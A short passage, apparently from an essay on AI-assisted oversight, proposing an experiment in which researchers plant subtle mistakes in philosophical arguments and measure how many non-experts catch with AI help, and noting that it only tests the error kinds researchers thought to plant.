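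In one such experiment, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many of them non-experts find with AI help. Even modest help could stop convincing errors from spreading, but only if it works on each kind of error, as in the earlier audit example. The experiment would measure only how well people catch the kinds of mistakes that researchers thought to plant, and training may favor other kinds.
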